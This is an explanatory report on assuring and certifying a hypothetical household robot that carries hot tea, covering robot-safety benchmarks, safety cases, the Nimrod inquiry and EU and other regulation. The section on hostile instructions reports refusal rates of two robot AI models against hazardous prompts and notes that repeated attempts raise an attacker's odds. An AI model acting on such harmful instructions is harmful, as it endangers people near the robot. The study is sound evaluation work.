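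*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of tasks in which the robot has to work around a simulated human hand that is holding something. The best of eight models, π0.5, succeeded in 51.3% of runs with unfamiliar objects and hand positions, and collided in 10.0%, so about a fifth of its failures were collisions. In many of the other failures, the robot hesitated, ran out of time or went for the wrong object. The paper attributes better safety to more training data, because the collision rate was 12.7% with a tenth as many demonstrations. But its test protocol implies about 150 runs for each figure, so collisions fell from 19 to 15, which could easily be chance.

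Some harms depend on the order of events. Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, wrote rules for these in a formal language and had software check them throughout each simulated run. One rule is

always (object grasped → (grasp stable until object released))

Other rules forbid touching a clean bowl after handling raw food or putting a second plate into an occupied microwave. The researchers count violations per occasion on which a rule applies, for the same reason that the tea robot's scald claim is per delivery. Among the seven models, those that completed more tasks did not necessarily act more safely, and even successful runs contained violations.

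Tsai and colleagues point out that the software reads facts directly from the simulator, such as whether a bowl is contaminated. A real robot would have to work them out from its sensors. A maker can therefore use these rules to score simulated runs, but can't simply install the same checks on the robot.

ASIMOV tests only whether AI models recognize danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which presents models with text, images and videos of dangerous situations based on real-world sources. Because no robot acts on the answers, a high score shows little about how the robot will move, though a low score would be a good reason not to let a model make decisions near a toddler.

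### Liquids, cloth, bodies and people

For the tea robot, the most important harms are also among the hardest to simulate.

| Method or benchmark | What it represents poorly or not at all |
|---|---|
| *FATE-VLA* | Harm of any kind, since it scores only whether the robot lifted the object |
| Predictive red teaming | Weight, shadows, and anything after the first image of a run |
| Veo world simulator | Contact with small objects, and anything later than eight seconds |
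| *OopsieVerse* | Injuries to people, and the exact course of breakage, burning and flowing liquid |
| *LIBERO-Safety* | Real contact forces, hardware delays and unpredictable people |
| *SafeManip* | Whatever the underlying simulator gets wrong, since it takes its facts from there |
| ASIMOV | The robot's own movements |

Simulators often treat liquid as a collection of particles. *OopsieVerse* can do this in only one of its two simulators, where it counts the particles touching an object. This count is enough to detect water on a laptop, but not to predict a scald, which depends on how much hot tea soaks into a sleeve and how long it stays there. Even a model made specifically for liquid in a moving container can underestimate how far the liquid will tilt, as it did with the robot arm's water.

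Cloth and soft bodies are also hard to simulate. A sleeve can catch on the robot's fingers, and a tablecloth can drag a mug with it. The force on a child's arm depends on how far the skin and muscle compress, so a maker should measure that force with a physical instrument.

The largest gap in simulation is probably how people behave. The moving hands in *LIBERO-Safety* follow paths set in advance, whereas a real child may react to the robot's movement by flinching, laughing or grabbing the mug. If testers have no validated model of toddlers, they can instead vary the simulated child's speed and reactions over a wide range. If the robot is safe across the whole range, the child's exact behaviour matters less. If it is safe in only part of the range, they need to test that situation with a moving dummy.

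### Hostile instructions and tampering

People may also try to make a robot cause harm. Cui and colleagues gave two AI models built for robots pictures of scenes with hazardous instructions, and recorded how often each model refused. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious instructions, 40% of those with a less obvious physical hazard, and 20% of those that concealed the danger. RynnBrain refused 56%, 72% and 36% of these three types, respectively.

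The test did not count needless refusals, so a model that refused every request would have scored 100%. The rates also cannot be used to estimate injuries per delivery, because nobody knows how often people will attempt an attack. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If a model has an independent 80% chance of refusing each attempt, it will accept at least one of five attempts 67% of the time.

Someone who tampers with the robot's software or sensors might be able to make it injure people without getting the model to accept a harmful instruction. Searching for failures in ordinary homes will not cover this, so the maker needs a separate security assessment. To test safety, the maker should check whether the force limits and independent safeguards still hold when the learned controller sends commands chosen to cause harm.

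### A simulator that a regulator accepted

In January 2008, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a computer simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal trials of automated insulin delivery. Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova had built it to test software that sets insulin doses. An overdose can kill, so developers had been expected to test such software on animals before people. With the simulator, they could test it on 300 virtual patients (100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children).

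The simulator was credible partly because it covers a narrow subject, how glucose and insulin move through the body. The researchers based its equations on experiments that traced the glucose from a meal through the bodies of 204 people. The virtual patients differ in how they absorb food and respond to insulin, so a dosing program has to work for more than just an average patient. The simulator also includes the errors of real glucose sensors.

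The FDA also gave the simulator a limited role. Developers still had to run human trials, which could reveal the simulator's errors. The first version modeled low blood sugar poorly, and the researchers improved this in a 2013 update.

A household robot has no equivalent. A dosing program works mainly from a glucose reading every few minutes, while the robot's controller responds to camera images of rooms that nobody has measured. But a maker could seek similar acceptance for a much narrower simulator, such as one that models how tea moves in one model of mug during an emergency stop. It could check the simulator against a few hundred real stops with water, at different fill levels and speeds, and then use it in place of thousands more. Physical trials of complete deliveries would still follow and would show whether the simulator had missed something.

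## Assembling the safety case and deciding whether to release

By this stage, the maker of the tea robot has bench measurements, fault-injection results, delivery trials and simulations. None of these is enough to support the scald claim, which allows one level 2 scald in 7.3 million deliveries. A *safety case* is a written argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that others can check whether the evidence is enough. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to disasters such as the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

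### Building the case for scalds

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a system of boxes and arrows. The claim at the top is a *goal*. Below it, a *strategy* explains how smaller goals support the main one, and each branch ends in a *solution*, meaning evidence such as a test report. Other boxes hold the context and assumptions. GSN only governs the form of the argument, so a correctly drawn diagram can still contain a bad argument.

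The top goal here is the scald claim. Its context includes the exact version of the robot and its operating conditions, which are one lidded mug of up to 300 ml at up to 85 °C. The strategy is to list the ways hot tea could reach someone and show that each is rare enough. If six ways share the limit equally, each may cause at most one scald in 43.8 million deliveries.

| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Depends on | Assumption most likely to fail |
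|---|---|---|---|
| A tilted, squeezed or dropped mug stays closed | Drops of full mugs on a test rig | Hardware (self-closing lid) | The owner uses the maker's mug |
| The robot slows down before it reaches a person | Dangerous commands sent to the speed limiter | Independent safeguard | The scanner detects the person |
| An emergency stop does not spill the drink | Real stops with water | Independent safeguard and lid | The mug is no fuller than in the tests |
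| The mug stays closed if the robot falls | Pushing over a robot that holds a full mug | Hardware (the same lid) | The tests included the worst falls |
| The robot hands the mug only to someone who can hold it | Handovers to volunteers and dummies | Learned controller alone | Customers behave like the volunteers |
| The robot puts the mug down out of a toddler's reach | Deliveries in homes with young children | Learned controller alone | The test homes resemble customers' homes |

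The lid is easy to test. Suppose the robot makes 3,000 deliveries without dropping a mug, so its drop rate is at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The sub-claim about dropped mugs then holds if no more than one drop in 43,800 opens the lid. The maker can show this at 95% confidence with about 131,000 drops in which the lid stays closed. A rig that drops a mug every ten seconds would finish in 15 days. Each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so together they give only 90% confidence unless the maker tests for longer.

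Where the robot puts the mug down is a harder problem. If one in 100 mugs left within a toddler's reach led to a scald, the robot could leave only one mug in 438,000 within reach. A fleet of 100 robots making 20 deliveries an hour could test for that rate in under three months, but the robot would almost certainly fail, since even the best controller in the trials by Nguyen and colleagues failed in 6% of its runs.

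Hawkins recommends keeping this chain of causes separate from two supporting arguments. A *confidence argument* gives reasons to trust the evidence, for example that the rig drops mugs the way the robot does. An *operational argument* covers what must remain true after sale, such as lids still closing after a year of dishwashing. When makers mix all three, readers struggle to find the main argument about risk.

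### What still depends on the learned controller

In their July 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues propose a way to measure how much of a safety case depends on the learned controller:

coverage = (1/N) × (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N)

N is the number of critical hazards, meaning those rated intolerable in the risk assessment. For each critical hazard, b is 1 if at least one barrier works without relying on the learned controller, and 0 otherwise. A barrier could be a mechanical limit, a safety-rated stop, a separate speed limit or an independently evaluated safety filter.

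If each row of the table is one critical hazard, four of the six have such a barrier, so coverage is 67%. If the owner uses an ordinary open mug, the barriers against dropped mugs and falls disappear, and coverage drops to 33%.

Yang and colleagues warn that this number does not measure the remaining risk, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensors and timing. The formula also gives every hazard the same weight, so a maker could raise coverage from 67% to 75% by splitting "dropped mug" into three hazards, one for each room, without making anyone safer. A separate learned child detector could count as a barrier even if it missed one approach in 1,000.

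The list of hazards that score zero is more useful than the percentage. For the tea robot, those hazards are handing over the mug and putting it down. Any change to the learned controller can invalidate the evidence for both. The evidence for the other four hazards mostly remains valid until someone changes the lid, the scanner, the limiter or the stopping software.

### Guidance on the rest of the argument

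The University of York publishes SACE, which is guidance for whole autonomous systems, and AMLAS, which covers their learned components. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides safety assurance into eight stages, the first of which defines where and how the system will operate. Version 1.1, issued in July 2026, mainly revises the last stage, verification.

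SACE requires the maker to argue that the robot is safe both within its operating conditions and outside them. For example, the maker of a tea robot has to show that if the robot is holding a mug without a lid, it will detect this and respond in a low-risk way, perhaps by putting the mug down at the back of the counter. SACE assumes that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe", and it covers only work done before deployment.

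The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* has six stages: defining the component's role, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The maker would have to turn "keep tea away from toddlers" into a measurable requirement, such as putting the mug at least 30 cm from the edge of a surface at least 90 cm high. It would then show that the training data covers such surfaces and test the controller on examples its developers have not seen.

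The original edition of *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) still appears to be current. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) illustrates the method with an object detector for self-driving cars. A detector is much easier to specify than a controller that chooses movements, because its output is right or wrong for each image. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to software that learns by trial and error, which is closer to what some robots use.

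UL 4600, an American standard, requires a safety case and lists many points for it to address. The third edition, announced in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), still appears to be the latest. The standard covers products that operate without human supervision, but it was written with cars as its main example. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), made no specific attempt to provide extensive lists for other products. A maker of household robots would have to add its own points about toddlers, pets and hot drinks. Even for vehicles, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes the requirements as necessary but "possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case.

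No maker appears to have published a safety case for a consumer robot. The closest public examples come from driving. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers cars controlled by vision-language-action models, the kind of controller the tea robot uses. It also cites a complete published case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that uses machine learning to detect pedestrians. A robot maker could borrow the structure of these arguments but would need its own evidence.

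### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people writing them start from the conclusion. A team that has to show a product is safe will look for supporting evidence and tend to overlook reasons for doubt. Nancy Leveson, who developed the hazard-analysis method STPA, has made this criticism for years, and people who favour safety cases take it seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias credible. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that a case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

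The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case, completed in 2005, had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The people involved had widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, according to his report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

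In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case had not been closed off or properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base did not help write the case, and officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

A robot maker could easily make the same mistake. After two years without a scald in employees' homes, its engineers might treat the safety case as paperwork for a product they already believe is safe.

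But Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable when properly used. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and giving a major role to the people who operate the equipment. He also warned that the complexity of GSN diagrams, some of them yards long, can give false comfort.

### Recording doubts and inviting criticism

Hawkins tries to reduce the bias by having the authors record challenges to their own argument each time they add a level to it. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false, such as a video of a four-year-old opening the supposedly childproof lid. An *undercutting* challenge weakens the support for a claim without showing that it is false. For example, the rig may have dropped only new mugs, whose lids close better than worn ones. For each challenge, the authors have to refute it, change the design or the argument, add a confidence or operational argument,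 or plan to monitor the problem after release. They keep even refuted challenges on file so that a reviewer can see what they considered.

Hawkins illustrates the method with an insulin pump whose hazard list contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the safety case authors add that hazard and a new claim about it. Hawkins has used only this simplified example and has not yet validated the method on more complex ones. Authors who challenge their own work may also overlook the hazards they missed the first time.

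A stronger approach is to have a second team argue against the safety case. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in argument templates written for Britain's defence research laboratory, suggest developing a counter-case to try to refute the claim. For the tea robot, this team could argue that it will scald a toddler within its first year on sale. The maker should judge the team by the problems it finds and give it access to the raw trial records.

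Independent review of a safety case is not enough if the reviewer checks only whether its authors followed the procedure. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. A reviewer of the tea robot's safety case should be able to choose some of the tests, watch them and report to someone other than the product's manager.

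Publishing the safety case would let burn doctors, parents and competitors look for hazards it omits. Makers may object that publishing it would also help competitors and attackers. Yang and colleagues suggest a compromise for robotics research that could also work here. The maker would publish what outsiders need to check a claim, such as test procedures and calibration methods, and show sensitive settings only to independent auditors. It could reasonably publish the sub-claims, test totals, assumptions and unresolved challenges without revealing how to build the robot.

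### The release decision

Yang and colleagues base the decision on the worst result in any safety-critical scenario, because an average can hide a dangerous situation. They describe two hypothetical controllers for a warehouse robot, each tested in 1,000 trials with people present. The first succeeds in 94% of tasks on average but makes 12 unsafe movements, which puts the 95% upper bound on its rate of unsafe movements at 1.91%. The second succeeds in 91% and makes two unsafe movements, for a bound of 0.60%. With a limit of 1%, only the second passes the safety test, although it completes fewer tasks. A 1% limit is far too high for scalds, but the maker could use the same rule for more common errors, such as coming too close to someone.

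Suppose all the tea robot's tests went as well as its maker could reasonably hope. The decision might then look like this:

| Claim | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions, most adults | Pass | The limiter keeps impacts within the measured limits |
| Collisions, children and people over 70 | Conditional pass | The reviewer accepts the maker's stricter limits on blows and pushes |
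| Falls | Fail | Nothing independent of the balance software prevents a severe injury |
| Scalds, adults and older children | Conditional pass | Only the maker's lidded mug, and only if handovers meet their limit |
| Scalds, children under five | Fail | Putting the mug down safely depends on the learned controller alone |

The maker cannot release the walking robot at all, because the claim about falls failed and the robot can topple onto someone whatever it is carrying. The operating conditions already exclude stairs, so the maker would lose fairly little by replacing the legs with a wide wheeled base. The maker would then have to repeat the impact and stopping tests and check that the new robot stays upright when a child climbs on it.

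The wheeled robot could then go on sale without permission to carry hot drinks near young children. Enforcing that restriction would be difficult. If the learned controller has to recognise both the child and the hot drink, the restriction depends on the same software that failed to meet the claim. Even if the owner declares that no young children live in the home, a grandchild may visit. A cautious maker would therefore not allow the first release to carry hot drinks in any home. A temperature sensor in the robot's palm, connected to the independent safeguard, could stop it from lifting a hot ceramic mug, though it might miss an insulated one. The robot could still carry cold drinks, fold towels and put away toys. Zhu and Cai similarly argue that AI systems in general should be allowed to do more only where evidence supports safe recovery and human control.

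Yang and colleagues recommend recording each decision as a go, a conditional go or a no-go, with exactly one person accountable for it. At the tea robot's maker, that could be the head of product safety, if that person can delay the launch without risking dismissal. If the chief executive can overrule the head of product safety, the chief executive is making the decision and should sign. The independent reviewer should sign a separate statement that lists the unresolved challenges.

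The release document should list the withheld tasks, the remaining risks, and the controller, firmware, sensors, calibration and mug that the evidence covers. The signature applies only to that combination.

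## Obtaining certification and knowing what it shows

The maker decides whether the robot is ready for release, but to sell it, the maker usually also has to complete a *conformity assessment*, in which the maker or an outside body shows that the product meets legal requirements. Many makers also pay for voluntary certificates because retailers, insurers and customers ask for them. A certificate covers only the requirements of the law or standard it names, and no widely used standard for household robots appears to set a maximum rate of injuries. The tea robot could therefore carry several marks even if nobody had checked the maker's claim about scalds.

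### Two certified robots

In March 2026, the American company Simbe obtained certification to UL 3300 for Tally, a wheeled robot that drives along supermarket aisles and photographs the shelves. UL 3300 is a North American safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots. It covers hazards such as fire, electric shock and injury from moving parts.

To certify a product of this kind, a laboratory examines a sample and its documents. Engineers check the battery, charger and wiring, try to tip the robot over, and see whether it stops safely when they introduce a fault. Inspectors may then visit the factory from time to time to check that new units match the sample. These checks provide good evidence about hardware hazards, because every unit has the same hardware and a laboratory can reproduce the worst case.

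The certificate names a product and a standard, but it does not show whether the laboratory tested Tally's learned behaviour. Only the test report would show which software was running and what the robot did when someone stepped in front of it. Tally also has no arms, so even a thorough test of its software would be little help in judging a robot that hands people hot drinks.

The second example comes from Europe, where many products must carry the CE mark. By applying the mark, the manufacturer declares that the product meets the applicable EU laws, often without an outside test. AiMOGA Robotics, a Chinese company, did use an outside laboratory for its humanoid robot Mornine. The company's press release *World's First* (2025) announced three certificates from the testing company TÜV Rheinland, covering machinery safety, radio equipment, and cybersecurity and data protection.

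The machinery certificate covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety. *Functional safety* means that protective functions, such as an emergency stop, work when needed and fail safely. According to the release, the assessment also covered the structure, power modules, laser sensors, operating systems and hazardous substances. The release mentions no test of learned behaviour, number of trials or error rate. There is therefore no public evidence that anyone tested how Mornine's learned software behaves around people, although the laboratory may have done more than the company announced.

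A certificate's coverage also depends on the robot's intended use. AiMOGA Robotics had placed its Mornine robot in car dealerships in Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, where it showed customers around vehicles. A certificate for that work would not cover using the same robot in a flat with a crawling child.

An assessor who receives such a certificate should ask for the test report and the risk assessment behind it. The most useful details are the software version, the intended users, and whether the laboratory tested the safeguards with dangerous commands or only watched the robot perform its normal routine.

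### ISO 13482 and its unfinished revision

The current edition of ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, still dates from 2014. It excludes fast robots, toys, medical devices and industrial robots. It covers other personal care robots only when people install, maintain and use them as intended or in ways the maker can reasonably foresee.

A second edition of ISO 13482 is nearly finished. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* describes a broader standard that covers commercial as well as personal service robots, accounts for physical contact with people and adds information on functional safety. According to iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. It was still a final draft in June 2026 and does not appear to have been published by early December. Makers can already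 design to the draft, because ISO normally makes only editorial changes at this stage, but certificates to ISO 13482 still refer to the 2014 edition.

The new edition may not settle much about how robots should behave around people. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that it addresses hazard identification, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no enforcement mechanisms for the complexities of people and robots working together. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, argues that these omissions are a problem.

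ISO does not appear to have replied publicly. A companion report to the 2014 edition, ISO/TR 23482-1, provides part of an answer because it does contain test methods. However, BSI's *Robotics application of ISO 13482 safety related test methods* explains that the manufacturer chooses the tests and their settings based on its own risk assessment, and may use different tests. If the tea robot's maker assumed that every drink would have a lid, as the team analysing the robot waiter did, it could leave out hot spills and still follow the procedure.

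Lee's point about enforcement is weaker, since enforcing rules is a job for authorities and courts, not a standards committee. The missing limits are more serious, but nobody has the pain and injury data needed to set them for toddlers or frail people. The committee could instead require each maker to publish the limits it chose, its reasons, and the worst values it measured. That would at least let outsiders compare certified robots.

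### Whether a household robot is machinery

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive. It is the EU law best suited to a robot that moves among people, but it may not apply to a robot sold for the home, because it excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" if they fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment.

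A battery-powered robot may run below 75 volts, too low for the low-voltage rules to apply. But the European Union explains in the regulation's recitals (its introductory notes) that appliances with Wi-Fi count as radio equipment and should also be excluded from the regulation. Whether a household robot is excluded therefore depends on whether it is a "household appliance".

The old directive has nearly the same exclusion, and the European Commission's guide to it defines household appliances as equipment for housekeeping functions such as washing, cleaning, heating and cooking. The guide lists vacuum cleaners as an example, but electrical gardening machines still count as machinery. To be excluded, a product must also be intended for private use at home.

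| Device | Likely category | Compulsory outside assessment of physical safety |
|---|---|---|
| Robotic vacuum | Household appliance | None |
| Robotic lawnmower | Machinery | Only for certain machine-learning safety functions |
| Humanoid for shops or hotels | Machinery | Only for certain machine-learning safety functions |
| Humanoid for households | Unsettled | Depends on the category |

The guide does not discuss household robots. A maker could argue that a humanoid that washes dishes and wipes tables performs housekeeping functions. An authority could reply that carrying tea to someone on a sofa, opening doors and fetching medicine go well beyond housekeeping, and that the listed appliances each do one job with familiar hazards. The authority's argument seems stronger, because a general-purpose robot has little in common with a hair dryer or a dishwasher. But the Commission starts from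 the maker's stated use, if that reflects foreseeable use, so a maker could probably defend its interpretation until an authority or court rejects it.

If the first reading prevailed, a robot would face stricter rules in a hotel lobby than in a toddler's home. The radio rules require products to be safe, but their safety objectives come from the low-voltage rules, which cover non-electrical dangers known from experience, and there is hardly any experience with household humanoids. The radio rules also allow the maker to do its own assessment of physical safety. A cautious maker would therefore treat its robot as machinery even if its lawyers thought it didn't have to.

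### What the Machinery Regulation asks of the tea robot

As machinery, the robot must meet many health and safety requirements. The maker must assess and reduce risks in the same order as under ISO 12100, with warnings as the last resort. Some of the detailed requirements are awkward for a robot that walks, carries liquids and uses learned software.

| Requirement | Difficulty for the tea robot |
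|---|---|
| The machine must be stable enough not to overturn or fall | A legged robot can fall if its power or balance software fails |
| Nothing the machine is holding may fall or be thrown | The robot may drop a mug |
| An emergency stop must be as quick as possible without creating additional risks | A fast stop can spill tea, and cutting the power can topple the robot |
| A machine with self-evolving behaviour must keep to its defined task and movement space | A general-purpose robot hardly has a defined task |
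| Such a machine must, where relevant, respond suitably to people and communicate what it plans to do | Nobody has an agreed test for this |

Taken literally, the first requirement might keep every two-legged robot off the market. But the European Union accepts that current technology may not allow a product to meet every objective, in which case the maker has to come as close as possible. Assessors could disagree about how close that is. One might accept a walking robot that rarely falls, while another might point out that a wheeled base would be more stable and already exists.

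The requirements contain no target rates for harms such as scalds or falls. If a maker follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has officially referenced for this purpose, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers. These standards are voluntary, and a maker can use another solution if it shows in its technical documents that the solution works. That freedom is useful for a new kind of robot, but it makes the quality of the maker's own evidence more important.

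### When an outside body has to assess machine learning

For most machinery, the maker can carry out the conformity assessment itself. But the regulation requires a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated for this work, to assess systems that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving".

This covers only part of the tea robot. A safety function is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. A learned detector clearly has a safety function if it stops the robot when it detects a child. A vision-language-action model that controls how the robot carries the mug has a different purpose, even though its mistakes can scald someone. When a machine contains a self-evolving safety system, the notified body has to assess only that system.

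In the tea robot's safety case, however, only the learned controller protects people from two hazards, handing over the mug and putting it down. If the maker presents the controller's careful placement of the mug as a protective measure, an authority could treat the controller as performing a safety function. But if the maker says the controller is only doing a chore, the risk assessment has no protective measure against a toddler reaching for the mug.

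Makers also disagree with some assessors about what "self-evolving" means. Almost all robot makers train a model, freeze it and install the same copy in every unit. On a narrow reading of the term, a frozen model does not evolve, so it needs no outside assessment. A European Union recital gives this reading some support by exempting software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions".

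The broad reading depends on how the software came to behave as it does. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that a system trained before deployment can still count if its design allows it to adapt its behaviour based on that learning. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* acknowledges considerable debate over the term but says that models with fixed parameters may be included. Intertek sells assessments of this kind, so it would gain business if authorities agreed.

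The law's wording leaves both readings open. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. The recital that explains the need for outside assessment also cites dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity, and the first two apply equally to frozen networks and those that keep learning. But the regulation requires makers to consider the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour during its life, which suggests change after sale.

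The broad reading makes more sense for safety. Freezing a child detector stops it from getting worse, but it does not show how often the detector mistakes a crawling child for a cushion. The narrow reading would also let a maker avoid outside assessment by keeping the model fixed between monthly updates.

No official answer is available yet. IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports in its *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* that the Commission's experts approved four chapters of a new guide on 5 November 2026. The text on AI-based safety functions was not among them, because its editors had not fully agreed on it. Even the finished guide will not be legally binding.

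A maker can avoid much of the dispute by using a laser scanner or pressure-sensitive skin for the safety function and using the learned detector only to slow the robot earlier. If the maker relies on the detector for safety, it should ask for an outside assessment and provide test results. If the detector missed none of 3,000 varied approaches by child-sized dummies, that would support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000. This rate still falls far short of performance level d, and the notified body should record the gap instead of reporting only a pass.

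### AI rules that moved to machinery law

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was due to impose its own duties on high-risk AI in machinery, so a maker might have had to satisfy two sets of rules for the same child detector. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of those duties do not apply directly.

The European Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through *delegated acts*, detailed rules that the main law empowers it to adopt. The requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in other products begin. They must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports.

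*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows workplace safety in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them. In principle, a maker should need only one assessment for the machine and its AI, though EUROGIP adds that this depends on what the delegated acts contain. Until those acts are in place, the existing machinery requirements apply in full, but no harmonised standards under the regulation show how AI can meet them. The maker may use standards written for the AI Act once the EU has referenced them.

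The new law also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The European Union explains that AI used only for convenience or automation does not perform a safety function, so a maker could argue that carrying tea is merely a convenience. But the definition still includes a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, and a controller that drops hot tea on a child seems to fit.

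If the household robot counts as an appliance with Wi-Fi rather than as machinery, this change does not affect it. The AI Act still applies directly to radio equipment, but under its original wording the high-risk duties apply only if an outside body must assess the product. A maker allowed to assess its own robot would probably not have those duties.

### Other European duties

Several other laws apply whether or not the robot counts as machinery. *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026), an overview by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes the main ones. The table adds the machinery dates from the legal texts.

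| Rules | Start | What they add for a household robot |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 | The robot must be safe throughout its intended life |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | September 2026 | The maker reports security flaws that attackers are using |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | Software counts as a product, and injured people can prove their case more easily |
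| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The requirements above, if the robot is machinery |
| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining duties | December 2027 | The maker assesses security risks and supplies updates |
| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | To be set by the Commission |

The liability directive could do the most to change how makers prepare their evidence. If a robot scalds someone, the injured person normally has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury. That is difficult when the cause lies in a neural network. Under the revised rules, a court can presume a defect if the maker does not produce the relevant evidence, broke a mandatory safety requirement, or sold a product that obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when technical complexity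 makes proof excessively difficult.

The maker can challenge these presumptions, mainly with its test records. A log that leaves out interventions, or a safety case that hides a known weakness, could therefore weaken the company's legal defence as well as endanger its customers. Osborne Clarke notes that responsibility may extend to component suppliers and to companies that labelled the data or trained the model.

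### The United States and China

Most consumer products in the United States need no government approval before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can set mandatory standards, seek recalls and penalise companies, but it does not examine each new product. Where it has set a standard, the maker or importer has to certify that the product complies. The standard for walk-behind lawnmowers, for example, requires the blade to stop within three seconds after the user lets go of the control. Household humanoids do not appear to have an equivalent standard.

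Robotics 24/7's *Robot Safety Experts Outline Updates to Key Industrial Safety Standards*, which is mainly about factories, says that many American robot safety guidelines are voluntary but that companies still have incentives to follow them. For a home robot, those incentives include retailers' demands, insurance and the threat of lawsuits. Rules are stricter in workplaces, where employers generally have to use electrical equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved. A supermarket's Tally robot may therefore need a certification mark that a family's humanoid does not.

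In early 2026, China's industry ministry set out a framework of standards for humanoid robots, which includes a part on safety and ethics. A framework like this is mainly a plan for which standards to write, and does not by itself require a household humanoid to pass a test. Most Chinese standards are recommendations unless a law makes them compulsory, and compulsory certification before sale applies to product categories on an official list. The framework could still become influential, because Chinese companies make a large share of the world's humanoids and may build their exports to the same standards.

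### Approval before sale or liability afterwards

Governments could require an outside body to approve every household robot before sale, or let makers sell robots without approval and hold the makers liable for injuries. European rules combine both approaches, while the American system relies more on liability.

Approval before sale is most valuable when an injury would be severe and permanent. Compensation cannot remove a scalded toddler's scars, and the toddler did not choose to live with the robot. Buyers also have no practical way to inspect a learned controller. Because every unit runs the same software, one bad version can hurt many people before a court hears the first claim.

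Suppose a robot scalds someone once in 100,000 deliveries, 73 times the rate claimed for level 2 scalds from the tea robot. If 10,000 robots each deliver four drinks a day, they will scald someone every two and a half days, or about 36 people in three months. At $500,000 per injury, the maker would owe $18 million, which a young company might not have.

A test before sale could probably have kept this robot off the market. To support a scalding rate below 1 in 100,000 deliveries, testers need about 300,000 deliveries without a spill that would have scalded someone. With lukewarm water and dummies, 100 robots each making 20 deliveries an hour for eight hours a day would finish in 19 days. Approval based on this test cannot establish the much lower rate in the claim, but the test can exclude a robot whose rate is far higher, if the staged deliveries resemble real ones.

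The best argument for liability is that it does not depend on an official knowing what to test. An approval body can check only the hazards on its list, and a maker may design its robot to pass those tests and do nothing more. A liable maker has a reason to look for every hazard, including ones that appear years after sale. Approval can also delay improvements, because if each new controller needs another assessment, a maker may wait months to release a version that puts mugs down more safely.

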